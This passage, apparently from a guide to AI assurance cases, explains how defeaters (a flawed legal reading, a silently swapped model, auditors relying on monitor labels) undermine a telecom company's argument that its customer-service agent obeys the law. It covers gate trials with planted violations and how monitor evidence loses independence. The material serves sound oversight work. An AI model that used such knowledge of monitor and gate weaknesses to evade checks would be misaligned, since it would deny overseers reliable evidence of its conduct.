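A defeater shows the company which parts of its argument to check again. Under the rules that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0, a claim loses its support if reviewers uphold a defeater against it, or if they investigate the defeater and can't resolve it. Every claim above it, including the main one, then loses support as well. At that point the company can't show that the agent is obeying the law, but this doesn't prove that the agent is breaking it.

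The table shows how three defeaters affect the telecom company's tree, with the labels from its GSN version. In each case, the total rate (G4) and the main claim (G1) also lose support.

| Defeater | Claims to reopen | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The legal reading is wrong about who can object. | The reading (C2), the list of duties (G2), and the test, gate and audit sub-claims for marketing (G5 to G8) and disclosure | The tolerated rates (G3) and, after a legal check, the evidence on the other duties |
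| The supplier has changed the model behind the agent. | The description of the deployment (C1), and for every duty the rate of attempts (G6), the gate's miss rate (G7) and the resemblance to live use (G8) | The list (G2), the tolerated rates (G3) and the legal reading (C2), if the agent's tools are the same |
| The auditors used the monitor's labels. | The resemblance to live use (G8) and any limit on violations based on the audit | The rate of attempts (G6), if testers didn't use the labels, and the gate's miss rate (G7) |

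If the reading is wrong, the company also has to recheck its list of duties, because lawyers who overlooked the daughter's rights may have missed other duties to her. Some of the repair takes little work if the company kept full transcripts, because reviewers can judge the old test runs and audited conversations again under the new reading. But engineers have to reprogram the gate and plant new violations, and testers need scenarios with several people on one account. Meanwhile, the company could stop the agent from making offers or showing call records on such accounts, and leave those functions out of its claim.

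A new model requires new tests and new gate trials even if the agent seems to behave as before, because it may attempt different violations, including kinds that the gate misses more often. The gate for contract changes needs no new trials, though, if engineers have verified that it refuses every change without a consent entry. Last year's audit is evidence only about the agent as it was then. The company should treat an unexpected model version in the log as a defeater.

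If the auditors accepted the monitor's label "billing support", the audit adds nothing to the monitor's evidence about marketing violations. For a limit that covers such violations, confidence then drops from the 99% given by the two legs of the argument to the 90% given by the tests and monitor alone, before any allowance for doubt about the legal reading. The gate's trials still count as evidence because the engineers know which violations they planted. For the audit to count again as separate evidence, the auditors would have to reread the 2,000 conversations without the labels, which would take about 330 hours.

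The company can't investigate every doubt this thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby allow it to accept a doubt that poses a negligible risk if it records the doubt and justifies the decision. They warn that minor doubts can add up, so ten might be tolerable when 100 would not. Missing timestamps in a few audited conversations may be harmless. If hundreds lack one, the company should treat the gap as a defeater of its assumption that the log is complete, which every duty in the tree relies on.
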